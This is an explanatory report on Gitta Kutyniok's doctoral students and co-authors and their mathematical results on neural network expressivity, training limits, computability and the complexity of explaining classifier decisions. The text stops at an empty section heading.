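# Gitta Kutyniok's doctoral students and collaborators in the mathematics of deep learning

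## Who worked with Gitta Kutyniok, and where did they go?

Gitta Kutyniok is a German mathematician who works on the theory of artificial neural networks. She holds the Bavarian AI Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU Munich) and previously held the Einstein Chair in mathematics at TU Berlin. Her doctoral students, postdocs and co-authors while she held these chairs have proved results on what networks can represent, how to explain their decisions, and when a network trained on some graphs works on others. The most relevant to this report are Philipp Petersen, Ron Levie, Jan Macdonald, Stephan Wäldchen, Adalbert Fono, Sohir Maskey and Stefan Kolek.

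### From shearlets to neural networks

Kutyniok received her doctorate in Paderborn in 2000 and her habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in Gießen in 2006, according to *Curriculum Vitae of Gitta Kutyniok* (Kutyniok, 2025). She then went to Princeton, Stanford and Yale on a fellowship, and in 2008 she became a full professor in Osnabrück. She moved to Berlin in October 2011 and to Munich in October 2020. For most of that time she worked in applied harmonic analysis, which studies how to break a signal into simple components and put it back together.

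Much of this work concerned shearlets, a family of building blocks for images. One can approximate an image by writing it as a weighted sum of fixed blocks and keeping only the most important terms. The fewer terms a given accuracy requires, the better the blocks suit the image. Wavelets, the older standard, are small oscillating patches, about as wide as they are long, at every position and scale. They represent isolated points well but edges badly, because an edge is a curve and covering a curve takes many roundish patches.

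Shearlets avoid this problem by being long and thin. To build them, one takes a single function on the plane, compresses it by a factor 2^j in one direction but only 2^(j/2) in the other, tilts it with a shear (the map that turns a square into a slanted parallelogram), and shifts it into place. At fine scales, this produces needle-shaped functions in many orientations, each about 2^(−j/2) long and 2^(−j) wide. A single one lying along an edge captures a long stretch of it. Mathematicians have proved that, for model images made of smooth regions with smooth boundary curves, the squared error falls like 1/N with wavelets and like 1/N² with shearlets, up to a logarithmic factor, and that 1/N² is about the best rate any reasonable system can reach on such images. The publications in Kutyniok's longer *Curriculum Vitae* run from a 2007 construction of shearlet systems with Demetrio Labate to *ShearLab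 3D*, a 2016 paper on computing with them.

A neural network also approximates a function with a limited number of parameters, so one can ask how many nonzero weights it needs for a given accuracy, just as one asked how many shearlets. Kutyniok and Petersen studied this question with Helmut Bölcskei and Philipp Grohs in a 2017 conference paper on memory-optimal networks, and in a longer 2019 paper they showed that networks can match both wavelets and shearlets. Imaging gave Kutyniok a more practical reason to turn to neural networks. In limited-angle tomography, the scanner can view the body from only some directions, so certain edges barely appear in the measurements. In 2019 she and six co-authors published a hybrid method in which shearlets recover the information present in the measurements and a network estimates the rest.

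Kutyniok and Grohs ran a seminar on the mathematics of deep learning at Oberwolfach in 2018. She was also the main organizer of a six-month programme on the subject at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge in 2021. She coordinates a German Research Foundation priority programme on the theoretical foundations of deep learning, which runs from 2021 to 2027.

### What a network is, and what one can ask about it

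Kutyniok (2025), in *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, a column in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, starts from a single artificial neuron. It takes numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts a further number, the bias. It then applies an activation function ρ to the total:

ρ(x₁w₁ + … + xₙwₙ − b).

In a ReLU network, ρ(x) = max(0, x), so positive totals pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. (ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit".) Neurons that read the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. If T₁, …, T_L stand for the weighted sums in the successive layers, the whole network is the function

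Φ(x) = T_L ρ(T_{L−1} ρ(… ρ(T₁(x)) …)),

and the number of layers, L, is its depth.

For example, the function ρ(x) − 2ρ(x − 1) + ρ(x − 2) needs three neurons. It is zero for negative x, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 2 and stays there. Every ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces (flat ones in higher dimensions) that meet at kinks. A ReLU network can therefore only approximate a curved function, and the interesting question is how many neurons or weights a good approximation takes.

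In the usual workflow, as Kutyniok describes it, one splits the available examples into a training set and a test set and chooses an architecture, meaning the number of layers and of neurons in each. One then trains the network by adjusting its weights and biases step by step, normally with some variant of gradient descent, to reduce the loss, a measure of the gap between the network's outputs and the correct answers on the training set. Finally, one checks the network on the test set, which was not used for training.

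Three research areas grow out of this workflow. Expressivity is the study of whether any choice of weights lets a given architecture do the job, regardless of whether training would find it. The classical result is George Cybenko's 1989 universal approximation theorem, which established that a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem does not limit the size of that layer.

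Researchers who work on learning study which solutions gradient descent reaches. The loss, as a function of the weights, has many valleys and saddle points. Gradient descent can get stuck in a bad one, but it tends to reach a good solution, for reasons that mathematicians only partly understand. Generalization is performance on unseen data. Modern networks often have far more parameters than they need to fit the training set, which statisticians traditionally expected to lead to fitting noise. Experiments instead show "double descent", in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows.

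Kutyniok matches the three areas to the three parts of a network's total error: the approximation error, the error that the learning algorithm adds, and the error on new data. A guarantee for a trained network has to control all three. A theorem that a good network exists is useful, but it covers only the approximation error.

Kutyniok calls her goal reliability. She points to accidents with robots and autonomous vehicles, systems that intruders can hack, privacy violations, and opaque, often biased decisions, and argues that only a deep mathematical understanding of training and decision-making can overcome these problems. Above all, she wants error bounds like those that other parts of engineering already have. She also wants mathematical definitions for legal terms such as the "right to explanation", which she discusses in connection with the EU's AI Act, so that companies cannot interpret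 them to suit their business. She insists that methods for explaining a network must themselves be reliable, "a fact which is often ignored". Part of the programme is to find out what cannot work. For some problems, no training algorithm on digital hardware can guarantee a requested accuracy, and she suspects that truly reliable AI may need analog hardware as well. Her claim that mathematics is the only remedy is a strong one, and protecting hospitals from hackers seems at least partly a matter for ordinary security engineering. Kutyniok describes the error bounds proved so far as covering many settings, though often specialized ones.

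### The seven and their careers

The Mathematics Genealogy Project, which asks readers for additions and corrections, lists ten doctoral students of Gitta Kutyniok. Petersen is the only one of the seven among them. He finished his doctorate at TU Berlin in 2016, and in March 2025 the University of Vienna listed him as an associate professor teaching a course on the mathematics of machine learning. He is one of several people in this group who kept working with Kutyniok after leaving. The two wrote *Mathematical Foundations of Spiking Neural Networks*, a survey of March 2026, with Fono, Singh and other colleagues. (Spiking networks communicate by the timing of short pulses instead of by continuous values.)

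Levie worked with Kutyniok as a postdoc, first in Berlin and then in Munich. His old page at LMU Munich lists papers with her from 2019 onward on graph networks, explanations of classifiers, and predicting radio signal strength in cities. He linked two of the group's lines of work, writing with Kolek on explanations and with Maskey on graphs. He later joined the mathematics faculty of the Technion in Haifa. Two years after he arrived, the faculty congratulated him on a grant for graph learning with unusual symmetries. He had received another grant the year before to analyze graph networks through graphons, which are limits of growing dense graphs.

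Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) studied which parts of an input are enough to determine a classifier's answer with a given probability, in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*. Kutyniok is the last of the paper's four authors. Wäldchen and Macdonald both received doctorates from TU Berlin in 2022. Wäldchen's thesis, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, addresses the same problem, while Macdonald's examines the interpretability, robustness and accuracy of deep learning for images. In its notice of the 2021 paper, the Berlin company dida describes Macdonald as its machine learning researcher, working between research and software development. Wäldchen has a staff page at the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB), with papers from 2022 and 2024 that he wrote with Sebastian Pokutta and others, but not with Kutyniok.

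Fono and Kolek were still doctoral students in January 2026, according to LMU Munich's *Members* page. Fono works with Kutyniok and the information theorist Holger Boche on what digital computers can and cannot compute, and on spiking networks. Kolek completed a master's degree in mathematics at TU Berlin in March 2021 and began a doctorate in computer science at LMU that May. In June 2026, LMU Munich's *Explainability* page still listed him as the chair's doctoral student and contact for the subject. Separately from his work with Kutyniok, Kolek lists two papers with Georgios Kaissis and others on differential privacy, a way to limit what a trained model can reveal about any single person in its training data.

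Maskey has written on graph networks with Levie and Kutyniok since 2021, but has moved furthest from the group's old subjects. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists his affiliation as Aleph Alpha Research, part of the German AI company Aleph Alpha. The paper is about quantization, which means storing a language model's weights with fewer bits each, and examines whether a fixed amount of memory is better used for few precise weights or many coarse ones.

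Maskey and colleagues first fit a formula in which N weights of P bits count as N(1 − e^(−P/γ)) full-precision weights, with γ estimated from training runs. At fixed memory N·P, this effective number always rises as P falls, whatever γ is, so the conclusion that it is best to use the fewest bits possible follows from the formula's shape as much as from the data. Their direct comparison of models with equal memory is better evidence. They trained models with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, about 12 billion at 4 bits and about 31 billion at 1 bit, and the 1-bit model did best on tasks that require generated text. They also found that choosing the permitted weight values by clustering the actual weights works better than spacing the values evenly.

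| Person | Role and thesis | Line of work | Latest position (date of source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp Petersen | Doctoral student, TU Berlin, 2016 | Expressivity of ReLU and spiking networks | Associate professor, University of Vienna (March 2025) |
| Ron Levie | Postdoc, TU Berlin and LMU Munich | Graph networks; explanations | Mathematics faculty, Technion (undated) |
| Jan Macdonald | Co-author; doctorate at TU Berlin, 2022, on reliable deep learning for images | Explanations; image reconstruction | Machine learning researcher, dida (undated) |
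| Stephan Wäldchen | Co-author; doctorate at TU Berlin, 2022, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* | Explanations with guarantees | Zuse Institute Berlin (undated, papers up to 2024) |
| Adalbert Fono | Doctoral student, LMU Munich; thesis in progress | Computability; spiking networks | LMU Munich (January 2026) |
| Sohir Maskey | Co-author since 2021 | Graph networks; later quantization | Aleph Alpha Research (February 2026) |
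| Stefan Kolek | Doctoral student, LMU Munich, since 2021; thesis in progress | Relevance maps; differential privacy | LMU Munich (June 2026) |

### Neighbouring names, and two papers close to alignment research

Felix Voigtlaender wrote with Petersen about how many weights a ReLU network needs to approximate functions with jumps. Martin Genzel completed his doctorate with Kutyniok at TU Berlin in 2019, and that year they wrote an introduction to neural networks for the newsletter of a German applied mathematics society. Mariia Seleznova finished her doctorate at LMU in 2024 and stayed on as a postdoc. She studies the neural tangent kernel, a theory in which training an infinitely wide network becomes as tractable as training a linear model. She and Kutyniok have examined how depth and the initial weights affect how well the theory fits networks of finite width. Raffaele Paolino works with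 Maskey on graph networks. They share first authorship of a 2024 paper on which graphs such networks can tell apart. *Research Group Gitta Kutyniok*, from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), also lists a 2026 paper by the two on when extra expressivity harms generalization.

Two papers that Kutyniok wrote with people outside the seven deal directly with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *SuperHF: Supervised Iterative Learning from Human Feedback* appeared at a 2023 workshop on socially responsible language modelling. In learning from human feedback, people judge a language model's answers, and training then shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. The standard method uses reinforcement learning for the second step. SuperHF, as its title indicates, instead uses supervised learning, which trains a model on examples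 of good answers. Gabriel Mukobi is the first author. Two co-authors have other ties to the chair. Silas Alberti wrote with Kutyniok on the expressivity of transformers, the architecture of today's language models, and Robin Windesheim worked with Kolek on explanations of image classifiers.

The more recent paper, *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks: Measurement and Pruning*, is due at a workshop of the NeurIPS conference in Sydney in December 2026. MCML lists its authors as Maria Matveev and Pascal Esser (both of Kutyniok's chair), A. Bharadwaj, Lucius Bushnaq and Kutyniok. Bushnaq comes from alignment research, where he works on interpretability, which tries to work out what a network is computing from its weights and internal activity. A network is usually called degenerate when one can change its weights in some directions without changing the function it computes. Degeneracy matters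 for pruning, the removal of weights that a network can do without. It also matters for interpretability, because weights that don't affect the function can mislead anyone who tries to infer a mechanism from them.

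## How large must a neural network be, and can a computer find it?

Cybenko's theorem leaves open how large a network must be, and Kutyniok and Petersen wanted to know the smallest size that works. In *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Bölcskei, Grohs and colleagues measured size by the number of connections, meaning nonzero weights between neurons. They proved a lower bound on that number and built networks that reach it.

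### Counting the bits in a network

The lower bound on network size comes from an argument about data storage. Consider a class of functions, such as images that consist of two smooth regions with a smooth edge between them. Storing any image in the class with error at most ε requires some minimum number of bits. A network that approximates an image is also a way to store it, since one can write down which neurons connect and with what weights. If each weight takes a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε), a network with M connections fits into roughly M · log M · log(1/ε) bits. If very small networks could approximate every image in the class, they would store the images in fewer bits than the minimum, which is impossible. So M must grow at least as fast as the minimum number of bits, apart from logarithms. For images whose regions and edge have two derivatives, this means at least about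 1/ε connections.

The argument holds only if the weights have limited precision. Bölcskei and colleagues point to a strange activation function that is smooth and increasing. With it, a network with two inputs and at most 117 connections can approximate any continuous function on a square as closely as desired. The weights grow enormously as the error shrinks, so their digits hold the information that would otherwise be in the connections.

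Networks can reach the bound by copying shearlets, the long, thin building blocks from Kutyniok's earlier work. The construction starts with the three-neuron hat function t(x) = ρ(x) − 2ρ(x − 1) + ρ(x − 2). The function ρ(t(x₁) + t(x₂) − 1) is positive only where both hats are, so it is a bump on the plane that vanishes outside a small square. A weighted sum of seven shifted bumps oscillates as a shearlet must. The proofs use smoothed or sigmoid-like activation functions instead of the ReLU, partly because the theory of shearlets requires smooth blocks. Stretching, tilting or shifting the result only changes weights in the network, so every shearlet needs at most some fixed number R of connections, however fine its scale.

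Suppose M shearlets approximate an image with error ε. Putting M of these small networks side by side and adding their outputs, weighted by the shearlet coefficients, gives a network with about R · M connections and an error of at most 2ε. Because shearlets are optimal for these images up to logarithmic factors, the networks are too. The same construction works for wavelets and for most other systems that stretch and shift a single function, so one kind of network does as well as whichever of these systems suits the problem best.

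Bölcskei and colleagues also trained ReLU networks by gradient descent on two test images, using a layout of connections modelled on the proof. For an image with a straight edge, the error fell faster than exponentially as they added connections. For a curved edge, training networks of different sizes did not come close to the predicted rate of 1/M. They reached that rate by training a network with about 10,000 connections, refitting its last layer with a method that favours few nonzero weights, and keeping only the M most important subnetworks. Many of the remaining subnetworks looked like shearlets, with large ones covering the smooth regions and small ones the edge. This suggests that large trained networks can contain near-optimal small ones, though two images and a layout taken from the proof are weak evidence for networks in general.

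### More dimensions, more weights

Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, proved a similar result for ReLU networks in any number of dimensions. Petersen was still at TU Berlin, but Kutyniok was not a co-author. They considered functions of d variables that are smooth except for jumps across smooth surfaces. A classifier is of this kind, because its answer is constant within each class and jumps at the boundary. If β is the smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives, then a root-mean-square error of ε takes about

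ε^(−2(d−1)/β)

nonzero weights. No networks can do better in general if each weight takes only about log(1/ε) bits.

The exponent comes from the jump. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so its output has to change from one value to the other within a thin layer around the surface, where the error can be as large as the jump. A layer of thickness ε² contributes a root-mean-square error of about ε, so the network must approximate the surface to within ε². The surface is locally the graph of a function of d − 1 variables, and approximating such a function to accuracy δ takes about δ^(−(d−1)/β) weights. Setting δ = ε² gives the rate.

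For ε = 0.01 and β = 2, the number of weights is of order 100^(d−1), leaving aside constants that also depend on d and β. That is 100 weights for d = 2 and 10^18 for d = 10, a million times as many as in a model with a trillion parameters. A small photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel, yet networks classify photographs well, so the functions that people want to learn must have more structure than smoothness.

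Petersen and Voigtlaender suggest one such structure, in which the input affects the answer only through k smooth features. Then f(x) = g(τ(x)), where τ reduces d numbers to k and g classifies the result, and the rate depends on k instead of d. With ten inputs but only two relevant features, the estimate drops from 10^18 back to the order of 100. This would explain why networks succeed on images if a few smooth features determine what an image shows, but the theorem does not test that assumption.

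They also found that a network needs at least about β/(4(d − 1)) layers to reach the best rate for smooth, curved functions. A smoother function needs fewer weights, but only in a deeper network. The required depth does not grow as the error shrinks.

### Why training may not find the network

These results do not show how to find the network from data. Two later papers that Petersen wrote without Kutyniok identify obstacles to doing so, both in the networks themselves and in computer arithmetic.

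*Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) studies the set of all functions that a fixed architecture can compute as its weights vary. For every activation function in common use, this set is not convex, meaning that the average of two functions in it may lie outside it. For example, a network with a single ReLU neuron in its hidden layer computes a function with at most one kink. Averaging two such functions with kinks in different places gives a function with two kinks, which the network cannot compute. Many standard proofs that an optimization method converges require a convex set, so they do not apply here.

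The set is often not closed either, so a sequence of functions in it can approach a function outside it. For example, two neurons can compute n · (ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1/n)), which climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/n. As n grows, this function approaches a sudden step, and the root-mean-square error on the interval from 0 to 1 shrinks like 1/√(3n). No ReLU network computes the step exactly, so training that keeps reducing the error must push the weights towards infinity. Petersen and colleagues show that this happens whenever the target has no best approximation in the set. If the error is measured by its largest value at any point instead of the mean square, the set is still not closed for most activation functions. It is closed for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but the paper leaves the question mostly open for deeper ones. Capping the size of the weights always makes the set closed,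 but it excludes some good approximations.

Two nearly identical functions may require networks whose weights are far apart. A tent of height 1/n with sides of slope n is almost the zero function when n is large, but a network of fixed size needs large weights to produce such steep sides. Gradient descent can therefore reach a small error while the weights are still far from the best ones. Since a small error usually means small steps, the remaining training can be slow. Petersen and colleagues suggest that this may cause slow training, but they do not measure how often it occurs in practice.

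Rounding error causes a different problem. Applying a suitably scaled hat function k times in succession produces a zigzag with 2^k straight pieces. Deep networks can do this with few neurons, and proofs of fast approximation rates typically use such zigzags, for example to approximate x². In *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation* (2022), Karner, Kazeev and Petersen asked whether gradient descent can produce them on a real computer. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works through the layers one by one, and the computer rounds the result of each operation.

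A neuron computes ρ(h(x) − b), where h is the function arriving from earlier layers and b is the bias. It adds a kink only where h crosses the level b, so to add many kinks, h must cross that level many times. If the slope of h is bounded, it can do this only through small oscillations around b, and b must then be set very precisely. Rounding disturbs b slightly at every update, so b will probably miss the narrow range that produces many kinks. Karner and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1/2 at each step, the number of straight pieces along a line grows at most almost linearly with the number of training steps, linearly with the number of layers and polynomially with the number of neurons. The proof assumes that slopes inside the network stay bounded and that most bias updates are either zero or not too small. They checked the second assumption numerically.

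In their experiments, lower precision reduced the number of pieces, but the number was already well below the theoretical limit. Rounding is thus one of several reasons trained networks lack exponentially many pieces. The researchers stress that trained networks might still reach the fast rates, but only with functions quite unlike those in the proofs.

### When no algorithm can guarantee the answer

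In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) studied a more basic limit, one that would remain on a perfect digital computer with unlimited time and memory. They considered the problem of recovering a signal x from measurements y = Ax + e, where e is noise and there are fewer measurements than unknowns. This problem arises in medical scanning. Many signals fit the measurements, and two common ways to choose among them are basis pursuit and the lasso. Basis pursuit picks the signal with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit to within a set tolerance. The lasso minimizes a weighted total of that sum and the misfit.

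A problem is computable if an algorithm can approximate its answer to any desired accuracy, given sufficiently accurate inputs. Boche and colleagues proved that basis pursuit (with tolerance below 1/4) and the lasso (with a weight below 5/4) are not computable. No algorithm that accepts every matrix A of a given shape, up to some fixed size, can keep its error below 1/4 for basis pursuit or 1/8 for the lasso. The result applies to all digital methods, including neural networks, because digital computers both train and run them.

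The difficulty appears even with a single measurement, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, where both coefficients are close to 1 and the tolerance is 0.1. If a₁ is slightly larger than a₂, the best answer is about (0.9, 0). If a₂ is slightly larger, it is about (0, 0.9). An algorithm reads only finitely many digits of each coefficient before it answers. If the coefficients agree in all those digits, it cannot determine which answer is right, and no single output is within 1/4 of both.

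In the same example, the algorithm's inability to find the exact minimizer may matter little. When a₁ and a₂ are almost equal, both answers fit the measurement and have almost the same sum, so either is nearly as good by the criterion that basis pursuit uses. It may well matter to a patient whether a bright spot lies in one pixel or the next, but in this case one can hardly tell which from the measurement.

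The theorem also concerns a single algorithm that must handle all matrices of a given shape. A hospital scanner has only one or a few such matrices, so a reliable algorithm for it may exist. The theorem describes the worst case, not how often failures occur. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only these formulations of the problem, though they think it highly unlikely that a new approach would avoid the limit. Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen had already proved similar limits for a wider range of algorithms, including randomized ones.

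### What rounding the problem changes

Real sensors deliver numbers with finitely many digits. In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when the problem includes this limit from the start. Fono and Kutyniok are co-authors, so the reply comes from within the same group.

They first extend the negative results. On continuous inputs, a classifier is not computable if two of its classes come arbitrarily close, because an algorithm may never read enough digits to decide which side of the boundary an input is on. If there is a gap between the classes, as between the intervals (0, 1) and (2, 3), an algorithm can check whether the input is below 1.5. Learning can fail even when the right network exists and is computable. For any learning algorithm and any fixed number of training examples, there is a network whose function the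 algorithm cannot recover exactly from any training set of that size.

Most of these obstacles disappear when the weights and data are whole numbers, which amounts to rounding to a fixed number of digits. Boche and colleagues prove that some algorithm can then always find a network that agrees exactly with the original on the training data. Any classifier on a bounded set of rounded inputs is also computable, because one can list every input with its class. But for images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey, the list would have about 10^1888 entries, and the learning algorithms in the proofs are similarly impractical.

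If the underlying problem is continuous and not computable, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the rounded problem gives nearly the same answer as the original. This difficulty affects applications such as scanners and self-driving cars, where the guarantee covers only the rounded problem. It does not arise for data that are digital from the outset, such as text or the position of pieces on a chessboard.

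The same reasoning applies to a system that should ask a person for help whenever it cannot solve a task. Boche and colleagues ask "Do they know when they don't know?" and conclude that, for a problem that is not computable, no algorithm can recognize all of its own errors. Partial warnings are still possible and would be enough in many applications. For example, an algorithm that decides whether a number is positive or negative can confirm its answer for every number some distance from zero and withhold confirmation near zero.

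Together, the two papers rule out a universal guarantee for continuous problems on digital computers. They do not show that a particular scanner or classifier is unreliable. For problems with finitely many possible inputs, the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

### A requirement for lawyers

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024), in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, connect these limits to the law. They require that the factors influencing a computation be retraceable, which they call the "algorithmic transparency requirement", and treat this as a precondition for calling a system trustworthy. For inverse problems, digital computers cannot guarantee this transparency to the same degree as the Blum–Shub–Smale machine, an idealized analog machine that stores real numbers exactly and calculates with them in single steps.

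A legal standard built on this requirement would demand more than a plausible account of a decision after the fact. It would also have to specify the problem and the type of hardware, because one machine may be able to meet a demand that another cannot. Otherwise a legislator could require a guarantee that no supplier of digital systems can give. However, physical analog devices do not store real numbers exactly either, because they have noise and limited precision. Colbrook and colleagues' barriers also apply to the idealized analog machine when its inputs are inexact.

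### Stability, spikes and dense networks

The bit-counting results above give the least that a network needs for accuracy, but stability can require more. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that, under fairly general conditions, a function that fits n noisy examples with d coordinates each and changes only gently needs on the order of n · d parameters. About n can be enough to fit the data alone. They measured stability by the fastest rate at which the output can change, which does not suit classifiers because their outputs jump from one label to another. A natural alternative is the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), an ICLR conference paper by Jonas von Berg, Massimiliano Datres, Fono, Maskey and Kutyniok, concludes that stable classifiers need overparameterization, that is, more parameters than the training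 data alone would require.

Fono and Petersen have also studied what spiking networks can represent, which is the subject of their survey with Kutyniok, *Sustainable AI* (2025). *Time to Spike* (2025), an ICML paper that Fono co-wrote, deals with networks that run in discrete time steps. At each step a neuron either sends a pulse or stays silent, so N neurons running for T steps have at most 2^(NT) patterns of pulses. If each input is held constant over time, the network can therefore produce only finitely many outputs, and its function is made of flat pieces, whereas a ReLU network's pieces can slope. Approximating a sloping function closely takes many flat pieces, and adding neurons or time steps can provide more. Timing can also serve as memory. *On the Universal Representation Property of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), which cites the survey, describes a neuron that fires at a checkpoint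 only if a pulse has arrived since the last reset. The earlier pulse leaves some charge behind, and the checkpoint pulse lifts the total above the threshold.

Levie's *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (2026) proves that certain ReLU networks cannot approximate every function of limited steepness, however wide the networks are. The result applies to networks of fixed depth, with bounds on their weights that model dense connections, once the number of inputs is large enough. The proof replaces any such network with one of limited width that computes nearly the same function, then shows that the replacement has too few parameters to approximate every function of limited steepness.

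## Can an explanation of a classifier's decision be guaranteed?

A relevance map scores each part of an input by how much a classifier's decision depended on it. For images, it is usually a heat map laid over the picture. Many methods for computing such maps existed by 2019, but researchers mostly judged them by whether the highlighted areas looked sensible. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), Macdonald, Wäldchen, Sascha Hauch and Kutyniok argued that the field lacked a formal definition of relevance, and proposed one along with a method based on it.

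### Keeping a few pixels and randomizing the rest

Suppose a classifier Φ gives an image x the score Φ(x) for "dog". Choose a set S of pixels, keep them as they are, and replace all the others with random noise. If the score hardly changes, S contains what the classifier needed. With y for the partly random image, the distortion is

D(S) = E[½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²],

where E is the average over the noise. The explanation is the smallest set whose distortion stays below a chosen limit. The terms come from data compression, where the rate is the size of the compressed file and the distortion is the error after unpacking it.

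An image with d pixels has 2^d possible sets, far too many to try. Macdonald and colleagues therefore give each pixel a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and mix it with noise nᵢ in that proportion, so that yᵢ = sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)nᵢ. They then use gradient descent to minimize

D(s) + λ(s₁ + … + s_d).

The final scores are the relevance map. The constant λ sets the penalty for keeping a pixel, and a larger λ gives a sparser map. A later version, *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021), replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the sum of the scores, so the user can choose the size of the map in advance.

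Computing the distortion requires the mean and variance of the network's output under the noise. Running many noisy images through the network can be slow, so Macdonald and colleagues instead pass an approximate description of the noise through the network, layer by layer. They treat the values entering each layer as Gaussian (bell-shaped). Weighted sums of such values are still Gaussian, but the output of a ReLU is not, so the method replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. For example, if the input has mean 0 and variance 1, half of the ReLU's outputs are exactly zero. The Gaussian that replaces them has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, and puts about a quarter of its probability on negative values, which a ReLU cannot produce.

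They tested the method on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and colour photographs (STL-10), with networks that were 99% and 93.5% accurate. For 50 images from each dataset, they started from pure noise, restored the original pixels in order of relevance, and recorded how quickly the classifier's score returned to its original value. On the digits, the score recovered faster than with any of seven established methods. On the photographs, it recovered fastest when few pixels had been restored, but other methods did better later. This test favours the new method, because it measures almost the same quantity that the method minimizes. The results are good evidence that the maps pick out small sets of pixels that preserve the score under this kind of noise, but they don't rule out smaller sets.

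### How hard it is to find the smallest explanation

Wäldchen and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could be guaranteed to find the smallest set of relevant variables. They studied a simplified case in which every input variable and the output are 0 or 1. They call a set of variables δ-relevant for a given input if fixing those variables and setting each of the others by a fair coin flip leaves the output unchanged with probability at least δ.

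For example, the function x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) outputs 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). With nothing fixed, the output is 1 with probability 3/8. Fixing x₁ alone raises this to 3/4, because the output then changes only if x₂ and x₃ are both 0. Fixing x₂ alone raises it to 1/2. Fixing x₁ and x₂ makes the output certain, as does fixing x₁ and x₃. If δ is 0.7, the smallest explanation is therefore x₁. If δ is 0.9, these two pairs are equally small explanations, so even an exact answer need not be unique.

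With three variables, one can check every case by hand, but in general there are exponentially many sets, and for each set exponentially many ways the coins can fall. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for every δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k variables exists is NP^PP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class NP^PP. The simpler class NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. In NP^PP, even checking a solution may require determining whether most of exponentially many cases have some property. Some forms of planning under uncertainty are equally hard. The theorem applies to neural networks because ReLU networks can simulate logical circuits of about the same size.

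Counting is the less serious obstacle, because one can estimate the probability by sampling. Suppose we only need to distinguish sets that preserve the output with probability at least δ from sets that do so with probability below δ − 0.1. Then about 220 random samples give the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, regardless of the number of variables, and more samples make errors rarer.

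Finding a small set of relevant variables remains hard even with this tolerance. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0. Calling all d variables relevant already achieves a factor of d, so no efficient algorithm can do much better on every input.

The proof builds a logical formula into a classifier. The classifier outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every variable in a very long extra list is 1. If some setting of the formula's variables makes it true, fixing those few variables is enough to preserve the output. Otherwise, preserving it requires fixing almost the whole extra list. An algorithm that could reliably tell small explanations from large ones would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, the standard hard problem in NP.

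These theorems rule out an efficient method that guarantees a smallest, or nearly smallest, explanation for every network. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019), the first version of the work, stresses that this is a worst-case result and that people regularly solve problems in practice that are hard in general. One can still check by sampling that a proposed explanation is sufficient, but one cannot generally guarantee that little of it is superfluous.

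Requiring certainty (δ = 1) would not help, because changing a small region of an image can often flip a classifier's answer. A set that guarantees the answer must therefore cover most of the picture, however small the object in it. A more promising way around the theorems is to weaken the requirements on the set. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) looked for sets from which variables cannot be removed, instead of the smallest sets overall, and showed that this is easier for decision trees and some other simple classifiers. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) gave efficient algorithms for a still weaker version, again for restricted types of classifier.

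### Why the noise calculation stays approximate

Macdonald and Wäldchen (2021), in *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions*, prove that ReLU layers do not exactly preserve any useful family of distributions described by a fixed number of parameters. With such a family, the 2019 method could have tracked the noise by updating those parameters at every layer, without substituting a Gaussian.

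There are three exceptions. The first is when the layers are only one neuron wide, which makes the network too simple to be useful. The second is when the distributions sit on finitely many points, which amounts to sampling. The third is when the link between parameters and distributions is so irregular that tiny changes in the parameters can produce disproportionately large changes in the distribution, which makes the link useless for computation.

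The proof works by counting parameters. ReLU layers can squeeze a distribution onto a line and then bend the line into a chain of straight segments. The number of segments and their lengths can be chosen freely, so describing a chain with enough segments takes more parameters than the family has. The theorem justifies using an approximation but does not bound its error, which could build up over many layers. Sampling avoids this problem but takes more computation.

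### From pixels to edges and questions

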